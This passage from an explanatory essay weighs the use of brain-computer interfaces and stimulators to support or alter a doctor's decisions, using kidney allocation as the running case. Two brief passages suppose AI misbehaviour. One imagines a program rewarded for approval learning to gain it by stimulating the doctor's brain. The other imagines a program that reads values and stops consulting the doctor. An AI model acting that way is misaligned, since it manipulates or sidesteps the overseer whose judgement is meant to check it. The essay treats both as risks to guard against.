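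A signal that follows conflict can't show which picture the person judged worse, because the formula uses only the absolute difference between the two ratings. Ratings of 80 for A and 75 for B give a conflict of 95%, and so do ratings of 75 for A and 80 for B, though the other picture is now worse. Even a perfect measurement of conflict would therefore reveal only that the doctor found the choice between A and B hard. Zhu and colleagues also looked for activity that followed how bad the chosen picture was, but found none in the regions that neuroscientists usually associate with value.

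A program could still use a conflict signal to decide when to slow down or ask for a second opinion. Response time provides some of the same information without a scanner, because participants took longer over closer choices. The brain activity was related to conflict even after the researchers accounted for response time, so it adds some information. But the results are averages over many choices, and a hospital would need a reliable reading from a single choice.

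### Brain signals as rewards

A noisy signal can be more useful for training a machine than for making a single decision, because the errors may average out over thousands of examples. In reinforcement learning, a machine tries actions and learns to choose those that earn a reward. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, the machine may take a very long time to find it. People can help by rating each action, but this is tiring.

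Some researchers have therefore tried *error-related potentials*, brief electrical responses in the brain when a person notices an error. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, explains their appeal, which is that they arise automatically, without interrupting what the person is doing. A decoder estimates the probability *p* that the observer saw the latest action as a mistake, and the machine adds this to its reward:

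total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − *p*)

The weight α sets how much the brain signal counts. When α is 0.3, the robot loses 0.12 if the decoder gives a 90% probability that the observer noticed an error, and gains 0.09 if the probability is 20%. A probability of 50% changes nothing.

Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, tested this on a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which had to carry an object past obstacles. The signals came from recordings of 12 people who had watched a robot in an earlier experiment. The success rate depended on α:

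| Weight α | Success rate (± spread) |
|---|---|
| No brain signal | 0.22 ± 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 |

A moderate weight on the signal helped, but a large one made the robot perform worse than it did with no signal. The spread in results is wider than any difference between weights, so the exact best value means little. Kim and colleagues found that at α = 0.3 the signal sped up learning for nearly all 12 people, including some whose decoders were only moderately accurate. However, nobody was watching the simulated arm, so the experiment tested whether a robot can learn from signals this noisy, not whether it can learn one observer's wishes.

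Kim and colleagues think that a large weight amplifies the noise and makes the robot too cautious. Invented figures can illustrate how this could happen. Suppose finishing the task earns 1, α is 0.5, and the decoder gives each harmless movement a 30% chance of looking wrong. Each such movement then earns 0.1. A robot that waves its arm harmlessly 100 times collects 10, so it gains far more from not disturbing anyone than from finishing the task.

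Near-infrared sensors on the forehead can also read reactions. They measure changes in blood flow, so they tolerate movement better than scalp electrodes, but the signal lags by five to seven seconds. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, recorded 25 people while they watched or controlled a robot and two simple video games. The decoders distinguished good from poor performance with an F1 score of 67%. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that were real with the share of real cases that were flagged. With three levels of performance, the score fell to 46%. Adding a small amount of data from the wearer improved both scores.

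A follow-up, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026), used these recordings to train a simulated robot. Adding the brain signal to the reward made little or no difference, but adding it to the robot's estimates of how good each action was in each situation worked much better. The benefit shrank when the researchers deliberately added errors to the decoder's output, which suggests that it came from the brain signal.

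In both near-infrared studies, a program produced the labels used to train the decoders by comparing each action with those of near-optimal robots or players. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may not match what the participants thought. Such labels are reasonable for a robot that drops a block, because most observers would call that a mistake. But a kidney program has no near-optimal player to use as a comparison for the choice between patients A and B.

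### Richer approval signals

The philosopher Robert Long has sketched three ways in which brain recordings might help to align AI systems, mostly based on conversations with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. A model could learn to imitate some of a person's brain activity along with their words, in the hope that it would think more like people. It could learn from an approval signal that carries more information than a yes or no. Or it could use recordings to narrow down which values fit a person's choices. All three only require reading brain activity, and Long thinks they might be possible with devices outside the head.

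The last idea might help separate a doctor's values from their forecasts, which is impossible from their choices alone. If doubt about a fact and a moral objection looked different in the brain, a recording could show which one caused a refusal. In a discussion of Long's proposals, one reader suggested measuring several reactions at once, such as approval, disgust and amusement, because people would find it hard to rate themselves on 15 scales. But some of the relevant brain structures are too deep to record from easily.

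These proposals depend on *grounding*, connecting a pattern of brain activity to the feeling it is supposed to represent. To do this, a decoder needs labelled examples. If the labels come from people's own reports, the decoder learns to predict those reports, including any mistakes people make about their own feelings. A doctor who cannot tell moral unease from tiredness, for example, cannot label either correctly. If the labels come from what researchers expect people to feel, the decoder learns the researchers' assumptions.

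Long himself leaves open whether brain signals would be much better than asking people for a rating from 1 to 10. Such a rating can carry up to 3.3 bits, compared with one bit for a yes-or-no answer, and it requires no decoder. Facial expressions, pupil size and heart rate also contain information about reactions. To justify the extra effort, brain recordings would have to provide information that these easier sources don't.

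More information about a person could also make a machine less likely to consult them. In the off-switch game, a machine waits for a person's answer because the answer provides information the machine lacks. A program that could read the doctor's values from a recording might calculate that it no longer needed the answer. If it then acted on a wrong reading, the doctor would have had no chance to correct it.

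### Reactions and considered judgements

Even if a program could detect with certainty that a doctor felt uneasy about giving the kidney to B, it would still have to determine how that unease should affect the decision.

A quick reaction can be useful evidence because it can reflect knowledge. An experienced doctor may feel that something is wrong with a recommendation before working out that the blood type on the screen does not match the one in the notes. An automatic brain signal is also harder to fake than a written comment. People who approve recommendations out of habit might still react when one is odd.

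But reactions also include prejudice, surprise and distaste. A doctor may flinch at a patient's criminal record and then decide, on reflection, that it should not matter. Some participants in the kidney interviews changed their views as they talked, and a system that took their first reaction as final would have acted on a view they were about to give up. Error-related potentials are also ambiguous because people can notice that an action is unexpected without thinking it wrong, as they might when the right patient is a surprising choice.

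An involuntary signal also fails the self-control condition, one of four that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. Unlike a button press, an error-related potential is not something the doctor can choose. Counting the signal as a decision would make the doctor answerable for something they did not do. It would also remove the difference between having a thought and acting on it, which people rely on whenever they consider an option they would never take.

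It is easier to justify using the signal to prompt a pause than to make the decision. Suppose a decoder detects 70% of cases of unease and raises a false alarm in 30% of cases without it, slightly better than the near-infrared decoders did. Suppose also that the doctor is uneasy about ten out of 100 recommendations.

| | Decoder reports unease | Decoder reports agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor is uneasy (10) | 7 | 3 |
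| Doctor agrees (90) | 27 | 63 |

If reported unease only triggers the question "Do you want to look at this again?", the doctor sees it 34 times, 27 of them unnecessarily. This is annoying, and the doctor may start to dismiss the question without reading it. But if reported agreement counts as permission, three transplants go ahead despite the doctor's unease, and nobody learns of it. A hospital could accept the unnecessary questions and rule out the mistaken approvals by always requiring a deliberate answer before anything happens.

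### How much time a faster channel saves

A doctor choosing between two patients, A and B, needs to send a machine very little information, so this kind of choice gives little support to the argument, often made by supporters of implants, that fingers and keyboards are too slow a link. The doctor's answer carries one bit if A and B are equally likely to be chosen, and less if the program can already predict it. If a model gives a 70% chance that the doctor will choose A, the answer adds only 0.88 bits on average.

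One bit takes a tenth of a second at 10 bits per second, the speed of Neuralink's fastest reported cursor user, and about a third of a second at 2.90 bits per second. In the kidney survey that repeated its questions, people took a median of about seven seconds over controversial pairs. If moving the mouse and clicking took one of those seconds, an instantaneous channel would save a seventh of the time, but it would save a doctor who spends 30 minutes on a real offer the same one second.

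Thinking itself may be slow. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, estimated in the journal Neuron in 2025 that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in about a billion. A fast typist, for example, produces 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second, and each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. They found similar rates in tasks such as solving Rubik's cubes and memorising cards, and argued that a brain implant would be subject to the same limit.

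Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in Nature Neuroscience that the brain works at more than 10 bits per second. They argue that the estimate concentrates on deliberate, high-level behaviour and leaves out the continuous processing that controls the body, such as the adjustments that keep a person upright. If they are right, an implant for a robotic limb might benefit from a much faster channel. But choosing between patients is deliberate behaviour, which the original estimate covers, so their reply does not support a faster link for that purpose.

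Explaining a decision takes more bits than making one. A doctor needs about 38 seconds to give 100 words of reasons aloud at 160 words per minute, and 80 seconds with an implant at Neuralink's reported speed. An implant would therefore slow down a doctor who can talk, but it could let a doctor with ALS take part in a decision they would otherwise be left out of.

Speed matters more for a person on the loop. An error-related potential arises within a fraction of a second and could trigger a brake before the person's foot moves. Near-infrared signals would arrive too late. A kidney booking, however, leaves the doctor hours to object. The doctor can spend more of that time reading the patients' records, and an implant that only records from the brain would not speed up that reading.

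### When software completes the intention

Because brain signals are noisy, designers often add software that predicts what the user is trying to do and helps them do it. Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles called such programs *AI copilots* in a 2025 paper in Nature Machine Intelligence. They tested the copilots with scalp electrodes on three people without paralysis and one man with paralysis. One copilot helped to steer a cursor towards the target it predicted the user wanted. Another used a camera to help a robotic arm pick up and put down blocks. With the cursor copilot, the man with paralysis hit targets at 3.9 times the rate he managed without it. He could move the blocks with the arm only when the copilot helped.

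Engineers also call this *shared control* or *shared autonomy*. The 2022 review *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* describes designs ranging from machines that pass sensor information to the user to machines that steer partly by themselves. The more the sensors help, the less the user controls. A 2026 editorial, *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities*, describes work by Douglas and colleagues in which several users coordinated several robots. Giving the robots more autonomy lowered the users' workload without reducing task accuracy. However, *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* (2020) reports that people preferred more control even when a robot that took over did the job better.

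A copilot can combine the brain signal with a prediction by multiplying their probabilities. Suppose the signal alone gives patient B a probability of 60% and patient A 40%. The prediction, based on the doctor's past choices, gives A a probability of 70%, as the weights did in the earlier example.

- A: 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28
- B: 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18

Dividing each by the total of 0.46 gives A a probability of 61%, so the system chooses A, although the doctor's brain activity pointed to B. If the copilot had been 95% sure of A, the signal would have needed to favour B by more than 19 to 1 to change the result. Letting the copilot's prediction outweigh the signal is sensible when the copilot steers a cursor towards a target, because an unusual signal is probably noise, but in a moral choice such a signal may mean that the doctor has noticed something new about this patient.

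When a copilot guesses wrong, responsibility depends on what the user could see and stop. If the system books the operation for A straight away, the doctor did not choose A and had no chance to object. The company that designed the copilot and the hospital that let it act should answer for the mistake. If the screen shows "Patient A" and waits, a doctor who confirms it takes on much more of the responsibility, like someone who sends a dictated message without reading it. But this is true only if the doctor has time to check and an easy way to refuse.

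Card and colleagues' speech system includes a step of this kind, since the user can correct each sentence after it appears. He corrected 23,566 sentences, changing about one in eight of their words. He also left many slightly wrong sentences alone, which does little harm in a conversation because the listener can ask what he meant. A booking system, however, cannot detect that "Patient A" was an odd choice for this doctor.

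Investigators would also need to know which part of a decision came from the person. A hospital could keep the decoder's raw output separate from the copilot's completed version, so that they could see that the signal had favoured B. Better still, the designer could have the copilot steady the cursor across the screen but stop predicting when the doctor has to choose between the two patients.

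## Devices that act on the brain while a person decides

Implants that only record brain activity for a decoder leave the doctor's thinking largely unchanged. Other devices affect it, either by giving the doctor information while they decide or by passing current through brain tissue. These devices fall into three groups, according to who decides each time whether the device acts.

| Arrangement | What the device does | Who decides each time | Example |
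|---|---|---|---|
| Warning implant | Records brain activity and shows a signal, but never stimulates | The user, who can act on the signal or ignore it | Seizure-advisory device |
| On-request stimulator | Stimulates when the user switches it on or approves a pulse | The user | Stimulator with a patient's remote control |
| Automatic stimulator | Stimulates whenever the recorded activity meets a preset rule | Nobody, though clinicians choose the rule beforehand | Adaptive deep brain stimulation |

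### The seizure-advisory trial

The nearest real case of implanted decision support is a warning implant for epilepsy. In a trial that ran from 2010 to 2012, surgeons in Melbourne implanted it in 15 people whose seizures had not responded to drugs. *Neural State Monitoring in the Treatment of Epilepsy* (DiLorenzo, Leyde and Kaplan, 2019) describes how the device worked. Sixteen electrodes on the surface of the brain sent recordings to a unit in the chest, which passed them by radio to a hand-held box. At first the box only collected data. NeuroVista, which made the device, then searched each patient's recordings for features that changed before seizures, chose the best 16 of 288 candidates and loaded a personal program onto the box. From then on, a red light meant that a seizure was likely, blue that it was unlikely, and white that the risk was in between. The patient decided how to respond,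 such as by taking medicine or going somewhere safe.

A light that is red 30% of the time will catch about 30% of seizures by chance, so the company compared its warnings with random ones that covered the same amount of time. To receive warnings, a patient needed a program that beat chance and caught more than 65% of seizures in the recorded data. Eleven of the 14 people who finished the recording phase met this standard, and ten reached the four-month check of the warnings. In two of them, every seizure came during a red light, though each had only three seizures in that time. The blue light was reliable enough to use in five people, and was right 98–100% of the time. Warnings came an average of 114 minutes before a seizure, but ranged from five minutes to 16 hours.

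The device also gave many false alarms. One patient had six red periods in two weeks but only two seizures, so someone who cancelled their plans at every red light would often have cancelled them unnecessarily. The trial found no significant change in anxiety, depression, seizure severity or quality of life after four months of warnings, although it had so few participants that it could have detected only large changes.

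Successful advice also made the device harder to check and retrain. Rita Leggett, one of the participants, took anti-seizure medicine whenever the light turned red and stopped having seizures, according to the magazine article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* We can't tell from her result how many of those warnings would have been followed by a seizure without the medicine. Many patients also needed the program retrained about every four months, which requires data from seizures.

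### Relying on a device and losing it

Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the participants. Four said the device had given them more confidence or control. One of them, Patient 6, at first found it "like an alien" but later said "It became me" and "with this device I found myself". Patient 4 ignored the signals and carried on as before. Patient 3 became depressed. She had never thought of herself as epileptic, and a box that was "always beeping and always red" made her feel she had no control over what she was going to do.

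The magazine article describes a similar reaction in Hannah Galvin, who was 22 when she joined the trial. She felt as if someone else were inside her head, and she hated the light, which flashed constantly. The device was correctly predicting as many as 100 tiny seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known about. Accurate information can therefore harm the person who receives it, and more accurate predictions would not have helped her.

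Patient 6 said that she was more capable of making good decisions and that "nothing could stop me". Gilbert and colleagues treat the second remark as a sign that she had a distorted view of her abilities, and point out that interviews cannot establish whether such feelings are accurate. A person who no longer fears a sudden seizure may well make better decisions, but a doctor who felt equally confident with an implant would still need to show that their decisions had improved.

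Gilbert and colleagues do not generalise from their six interviews, which are too few to show how common each reaction is. They recommend measuring, before surgery, how patients see themselves and their illness, and suggest that researchers may be justified in turning away people who already struggle with this.

Leggett had used her device for three years when NeuroVista ran out of money in 2013 and surgeons had to remove it. She felt as if she had left part of herself behind. When a journalist visited her in 2020, she wept and said, "I miss my device." In *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, Cassinadri and Ienca (2024) analyse the case of a "patient R", whose sense of agency and self was interrupted when she lost her implant against her will. They consider theories on which an external device can be part of a person's mind, so that removing it takes away part of the person, and theories on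 which the mind is entirely inside the head. On the latter, the device is a tool, but losing it can still do lasting harm if it is important enough to the person.

People can become strongly attached to a device even if it gives no advice. Gilbert (2025), in *The Psychological Impacts of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces on Human Agency and Autonomy*, reports on a quadriplegic patient in a BCI trial. Long use could make users feel more in control and see themselves as part of the system, but it also brought a risk of overreliance and "borderline addiction".

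For the kidney doctor's case, the trial is more useful for learning how people live with implanted advice than for deciding whether to implant it. NeuroVista put electrodes inside the skull because the information it needed was there. *Seizure Forecasting* reports that even for seizures, researchers have since made forecasts with electrodes under the skin, and have done better than chance using only patients' diaries. Blood types and survival rates are not in the doctor's brain, and a screen can display them well.

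A warning implant could, however, give the doctor information about their own state. A red light might mean that their attention was failing, for example after 22 hours awake. Training the program would require many examples of the doctor judging well and badly. Lapses of attention might provide these, because a test can show that the doctor missed a number on the screen, but a bad moral judgement would be much harder to label. Like Galvin's light, a signal that correctly marked every brief lapse could also make a competent doctor doubt sound decisions.

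### Stimulation on request

Conventional deep brain stimulation delivers current at settings a clinician chooses. In some trials, patients can turn the device on or off but cannot change the strength. One researcher interviewed for *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues, 2020) called this limit a wise precaution, because people could misuse a device that stimulates the brain's reward system.

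In *Neural Implants and the TRICK to Autonomy*, Kiener and Douglas explore the same worry with an imaginary implant that predicts seizures and prevents them with electrical pulses. Daniel, who controls his own device, finds a setting that makes him deeply calm. He chooses it more often and at higher strengths, until the pursuit of calm dominates his life. He requests every pulse, so a record of his approvals would suggest that he is in full control.

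A kidney doctor with such a device could press a button to feel calmer or more alert before a difficult choice. Doctors already drink coffee for similar reasons, and nobody thinks this disqualifies them, so changing one's own brain state before a decision is not wrong in itself. But a hospital would need to know whether the stimulation also changed how the doctor weighed the patients' claims. The doctor might not notice such a change, and would have less reason to look for one when feeling calm.

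Changes in how people see themselves can also follow successful treatment. The magazine article says that deep brain stimulation greatly helps most patients, but it also describes a 2006 French study of people whose operations were otherwise successful. Two years after surgery, 65% had seen a marriage or relationship break down and 64% wanted to leave their careers, though their intellect had not declined and their anxiety and depression were no worse. One patient felt like an electronic doll. Frederic Gilbert, the philosopher who interviewed the seizure-trial participants, suspects that some couples had built their relationship around the illness and could not adjust when it receded. If so, the stimulation may have changed people's lives mainly by relieving their symptoms, as an effective drug might have done.

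### Adaptive deep brain stimulation

An automatic stimulator adjusts itself. In Parkinson's disease, electrodes deep in the brain can pick up a rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles per second, known as the beta band, which tends to be too strong when movement is slow and stiff. Lu and Miao (2026), in *Closed-loop neuromodulation*, describe the loop as sensing the signal, decoding it and changing the stimulation. A common design uses two thresholds:

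1. If beta activity rises above the upper threshold, the device increases the current.
2. If beta activity falls below the lower threshold, the device reduces the current.
3. If beta activity is between the two, the device leaves the current alone.

Suppose a clinician sets the thresholds for beta activity at 20 and 40 units and allows a current of 2 to 3 milliamps (these numbers are invented). When the patient's medicine wears off and beta activity reaches 45, the current climbs towards 3 milliamps. When the next dose brings beta activity down to 15, the current falls towards 2. The gap between the thresholds stops the device from reacting to every small fluctuation.

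Lu and Miao put the delay between signal and response at roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds, too short for anyone to read a question and answer it. The patient can at most be on the loop, able to switch the device off. People still make the important choices in advance, when they decide which signal to follow, where to set the thresholds and how much current to allow.

Regulators in Europe and the United States approved an adaptive system made by Medtronic for Parkinson's disease in early 2025, so some patients now receive it outside research trials. Evidence that adaptive stimulation works better than constant stimulation is limited. Lu and Miao cite a study of five people in which movement improved 35% more with adaptive stimulation. They also cite a study of 62 people in which the two methods controlled movement about equally well, but adaptive stimulation had fewer side effects.

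A patient with epilepsy might prefer an automatic stimulator to a warning. An approved device detects the start of a seizure and delivers a pulse within about half a second, which leaves no time for the patient to approve it. Among 324 users, the median reduction in seizures after three years was 82%. Few of them would want to approve each pulse even if they could. The patient gives up little by handing over this decision, since they have already decided that they do not want seizures.

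The same reasoning is less convincing when the signal represents a mood. Lu and Miao describe one person with severe depression whose device stimulated the brain in response to a pattern of activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. The person recovered quickly and stayed well. But a low mood can be an illness or a reasonable response to bad news. To treat only the illness, a device has to tell the two apart.

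Muñoz and colleagues interviewed 23 people, nearly all of whom worked on trials of adaptive stimulation. Fifteen raised problems with automatic adjustment and programming, 13 raised patients' autonomy and control, and seven raised effects on personality and identity. One interviewee imagined a patient enjoying a weekend at a family wedding. If the device wrongly classified the patient's good mood as hypomania, an abnormally elevated mood, it might change the stimulation and bring the patient's depression back. Another suggested that the device could notify the patient before a change and let them override it.

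That suggestion would turn an automatic stimulator into one that a person supervises. It might suit slow changes in mood, but a patient receiving 50 announcements a day would probably stop reading them. A patient might also not be able to tell whether an announced change was a mistake. The interviews covered researchers' fears rather than patients' experiences, and Muñoz and colleagues did not measure how often such errors occur.

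### Stimulation and moral choices

None of these medical devices is designed to change anyone's moral views, but laboratory experiments suggest that brain stimulation can change them slightly, even when applied from outside the head.

Hu, Moisa and Ruff (2026), in *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior*, tested whether synchronising the brain's frontal and parietal regions makes people more generous. The team had previously found that people whose two regions were more closely in step at high frequencies made more altruistic choices. That might have been a coincidence, or both might have had some other cause, so the researchers placed electrodes on the scalp over the two regions and applied currents that rose and fell together 72 times a second.

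The analysis covered 44 students in Zurich. Each made 540 choices between two ways of dividing money with a stranger, such as keeping 24 tokens and giving 74, or keeping 20 and giving 85. A token was worth half a Swiss franc, and a random selection of choices counted for real payment. The researchers analysed only the roughly 312 choices in which being generous cost the participant money. Everyone received the 72-cycle current, a 12-cycle current for comparison, and a sham treatment with only brief bursts, in alternating blocks. Participants did not know which one they were receiving.

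| Stimulation | Generous choices | When the participant had less than the stranger | When the participant had more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 cycles per second | 16% | 12% | 20% |
| Sham | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| 12 cycles per second | 14% | 10% | 19% |

The current produced about one extra generous choice in 100 compared with sham stimulation, and about two compared with the slower current. The researchers fitted a model in which each person gives some weight to the stranger's payoff. This weight rose from 0.13 to 0.15, and the model did better than an alternative in which stimulation changed how consistently people chose. If that is right, the current changed what people cared about rather than just making their choices more random.

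Hu and colleagues describe the increase in altruism as substantial, which seems too strong for an effect of this size. The evidence is also fairly weak. The effect on choices was significant only in a one-sided test, which counts only effects in the predicted direction, although the change in the fitted weight passed a stricter test. The effect appeared mainly when participants had less than the stranger, but it was not significantly larger than when they had more. The researchers also did not record brain activity during stimulation, so they could not confirm that the two regions had synchronised.

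Magnetic stimulation has affected a different part of moral judgement. Panico, Ferrara and colleagues (2024), in *The involvement of rTPJ in intention attribution during social decision making*, stimulated the right temporoparietal junction, part of which also responded to moral conflict in the scanner study by Zhu and colleagues. Participants received offers from another player on how to divide ten coins. If they refused an offer, neither player got anything. Offering two coins is unfair if the other player could have offered five, but less blameworthy if the only alternative was also two coins. As each offer appeared, a coil held against the participant's head delivered five magnetic pulses in half a second, either to the temporoparietal junction or, for comparison, to the top of the head.

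Stimulating the temporoparietal junction with pulses made participants refuse more of the unfair offers that the other player could not have avoided. It made no significant difference to how often they refused fair offers or avoidable unfair ones. The researchers conclude that the pulses interfered with people's ability to take the other player's intentions into account. The main analysis included only 19 women, all students. They believed they were playing against a real person, but a computer made the offers.

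Studies of this region do not all agree. Panico and colleagues cite one in which electrical stimulation increased charitable giving and another in which magnetic stimulation had no effect on willingness to help. All these experiments make it plausible that an implant could shift a doctor's moral judgement, but because they involved brief stimulation and small stakes, they cannot show how far or for how long.

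Even a small shift could matter in a close case. In the experiment on generosity, the 72-cycle current multiplied the odds of a generous choice by about 1.2. If some form of stimulation raised a doctor's odds of choosing patient A by the same factor, a doctor who was evenly divided would choose A 55% of the time, while one who was already 95% likely to choose A would become 96% likely. The effect would be greatest in hard cases, which are the ones a well-designed program hands to a person.

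The effects of the magnetic pulses suggest another kind of error, in which a doctor is less able to take circumstances into account. If patient B missed several dialysis sessions because there was no bus to the clinic, the doctor might hold this against B as if B had chosen to stay at home.

### A check that the device can alter

A doctor's approval protects patients only if it depends on whether the plan is good. Similarly, asking a person in the off-switch game is worthwhile because the answer depends on whether the proposed action is good. A device that can shift the doctor's judgement makes approval depend less on the plan's quality, even if the doctor still has to approve every plan.

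The earlier example of a program that is right 95% of the time illustrates the harm this does. A good plan gains 10 and a bad one loses 10, so the program scores 9 on average if it acts without asking. Suppose it asks a doctor who allows every good plan, but whom stimulation makes less likely to object to bad ones.

| Bad plans the doctor stops | Plans the doctor approves | Value of asking | Gain over acting without asking |
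|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 9.40 | 0.40 |
| 40% | 98% | 9.20 | 0.20 |
| None | 100% | 9.00 | 0 |

As the check gets weaker, the doctor agrees with the program more often. A hospital that measured success by agreement would mistake this for improvement.

A device can distort a person's decision without anyone intending it to. Kiener and Douglas imagine Robert, who has bipolar disorder and an implant that steadies his emotions. He is considering a stressful job far from his family and his therapist. Whenever he starts to feel anxious about the job, the implant calms him, so he never feels the force of the reasons against taking it. He takes the job and his health suffers. A kidney doctor with the same implant might not feel the unease that would otherwise have made them recheck a recommendation.

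The danger would be greater if the program giving the advice also controlled the stimulation. Some researchers have trained robots with reward signals taken from observers' brains. If a kidney program were rewarded for each sign of the doctor's approval and could also stimulate the doctor's brain, it might learn to get approval through stimulation because that was easier than finding a better plan. Written advice can influence a doctor's judgement too, but the doctor can reread and dispute it, and a colleague can inspect it later.

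A hospital should keep the decision-support program separate from the brain stimulator, so that the program cannot stimulate the doctor who judges its recommendations. It could also plant faulty recommendations in practice cases and compare how many the doctor catches with the stimulator on and off. This would detect a loss of vigilance, but a change in how the doctor weighs moral considerations would be harder to interpret.

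Switching the stimulator off may not reveal the doctor's real judgement, because a doctor with Parkinson's disease may be in pain or exhausted without stimulation, and so less able to think about the patients. It would be unfair to bar such a doctor from allocating kidneys merely because a device affects their brain, since illness and medicines do too. If the doctor chooses differently with the stimulator on and off, the hospital could ask a second doctor to review the affected cases.

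### Being kept in the loop

Philosophers disagree about whether devices like these threaten autonomy or support it. Drawing on the same seizure trial, Gilbert, O'Brien and Cook (2018) argue in *The Effects of Closed-Loop Brain Implants on Autonomy and Deliberation* that a warning keeps patients in the "decisional loop" because it lets them choose a response before the seizure comes. They argue that this can improve patients' lives, but they also see ethical risks in it. Galvin's experience illustrates one such risk, since every red light presented her with a problem she had not asked to think about, and the problem remained even though she was free to ignore it.

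Patients may reasonably prefer not to decide so often, and an automatic stimulator would spare them from having to. The kidney doctor's position is different because making difficult decisions for others is part of the job. A hospital can reduce the number of warnings or share the cases among more doctors, but it should not hand the moral decision to a device just because doctors find it a burden.

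Relational accounts of autonomy start from the fact that nobody decides entirely alone. Friends remind people of their plans, notice when they are not themselves and talk them out of mistakes. Sara Goering and colleagues have applied this idea to brain stimulation for psychiatric conditions, and think a device can support a person's agency in a similar way. Leggett's case fits this view well, because she depended heavily on her implant and it allowed her to do more of what she wanted.

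On this account, dependence is not itself a loss of autonomy, so the kind of support a person depends on matters. A colleague who tells the kidney doctor, "You've been awake for 22 hours, so let someone else take this one," helps the doctor decide well. A warning implant could do much the same. An automatic stimulator that made the tired doctor feel confident would be unlike a good colleague, because the doctor could not ask it for reasons or disagree with it. Relational accounts therefore support warning implants more strongly than stimulators in this role, though a stimulator that relieves an illness may still help the doctor think.

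### Implants compared with nudges

A *nudge*, such as putting salads at the front of a cafeteria, makes people more likely to pick one option by changing the setting of the choice, without removing the other options. Kiener and Douglas take three tests from the debate about nudges and ask whether they also work for implants. They define autonomy as making and carrying out decisions in line with one's own values, beliefs and preferences.

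An influence passes the test of transparency if people can find out that it is affecting them. Kiener and Douglas distinguish knowing what a device does in general (*type transparency*) from knowing about each occasion on which it acts (*token transparency*). In their example, Maya finds seizure warnings almost as disabling as the seizures, so she chooses a mode in which her implant prevents seizures without telling her. She still knows what the implant does, so she has given up only token transparency, and this arguably leaves her freer to live as she wants.

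Maya can make this trade because the seizures are her own, but the kidney doctor can't make it on the patients' behalf. If a stimulator acted while the doctor was choosing between A and B, the hospital would need a record of when, even if the doctor preferred not to know. The doctor could choose not to see the record while deciding and let someone else review it afterwards.

An influence fails the test of rationality if it makes people worse at responding to reasons. Robert's implant fails because it mutes useful anxiety. But Kiener and Douglas also describe Taylor, who is recovering from trauma and suppresses painful emotions in order to benefit from therapy. Taylor becomes less responsive to some reasons for a while, with the aim of becoming more autonomous later. A doctor could make the same choice for their own treatment, but should not allocate kidneys in the meantime, because Patient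 B would not benefit from the doctor's better judgement later.

An influence passes the resistibility test if people can easily avoid it. Kiener and Douglas think hard-to-resist influences are a warning sign but do not always reduce autonomy. Alex, a student with epilepsy, has an implant that makes him feel tired when more studying might cause a seizure. The tiredness is hard to resist, but it helps him pursue his own goal of staying healthy when he might otherwise ignore the risk.

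This defence works because Alex has already settled on the goal. A hospital could similarly defend a device that made the doctor want to stop after too many hours on duty, but not one that made the doctor favour younger patients, because whether to favour them is part of what the doctor is supposed to decide.

Kiener and Douglas add another test, *consent kinetics*, for devices that change whether their users go on agreeing to treatment. In their example, Victor is a pianist whose mood implant works well but takes away his passion for music. Later it also makes his hands less nimble. Other treatments would spare his hands, but he no longer cares about playing and chooses to keep the implant. He understands the facts and could pass a test of mental capacity. But the implant may have caused the indifference that his consent now depends on.

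Kiener and Douglas recommend several conversations over time, possibly with the stimulation reduced or paused. They also suggest asking patients before surgery how doctors should handle their later consent. Before their own surgery, a kidney doctor could make a similar agreement with the hospital, for example to stop allocating organs if two colleagues notice a marked change in how the doctor treats older patients. The doctor would be poorly placed to judge the change alone, because they might see nothing wrong with it after surgery.

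Ordinary nudges are less likely to raise this problem. A person can leave a cafeteria and think about the salads later, but an implant stays with them while they decide whether to keep it.

### Autonomy as the basic value

Richter (2026) argues in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* that autonomy has to come before other values when people assess BCIs. Earlier work by Schönau and colleagues treated agency, the capacity to act, as more basic, on the grounds that a device can damage someone's ability to act before any question arises about whether their actions are autonomous. Richter responds that a movement counts as an action only if the person can take a stance towards it as their own. Otherwise it is just something that happens, like sugar dissolving in water. He also thinks that patients with stimulators who say "I feel like a robot" can feel estranged only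 because they still have a self to be estranged from.

Richter distinguishes operational, strategic and moral autonomy. In the kidney case, checking blood types would be an operational task, working out a chain of swaps a strategic one, and deciding whose claim should come first a moral one. He holds that machines can work at the first two levels but not at the moral one, because they behave according to dispositions, while moral agents recognise obligations and hold one another to them. People can therefore delegate the first two levels without giving up moral autonomy.

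A hospital can reserve the choice between patients for a person because patients are owed a decision from someone who can answer for it. This reason applies whatever machines may be capable of, so the hospital does not have to settle the disputed question of whether they could ever reach the moral level.

The levels are more useful for dividing up tasks than for predicting what stimulation will do. A device that steadies a surgeon's hand has only an operational task, but the same current might also make the surgeon more impulsive. Richter accepts that a person whose personality changes greatly under stimulation may still act intentionally, and that this makes it hard to decide what is authentic and who is responsible. A hospital would therefore have to examine how the surgeon chooses between patients after the device is implanted, even if it was meant only to stop a tremor.

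## Physical risk, hacking and legal protection of brain implants

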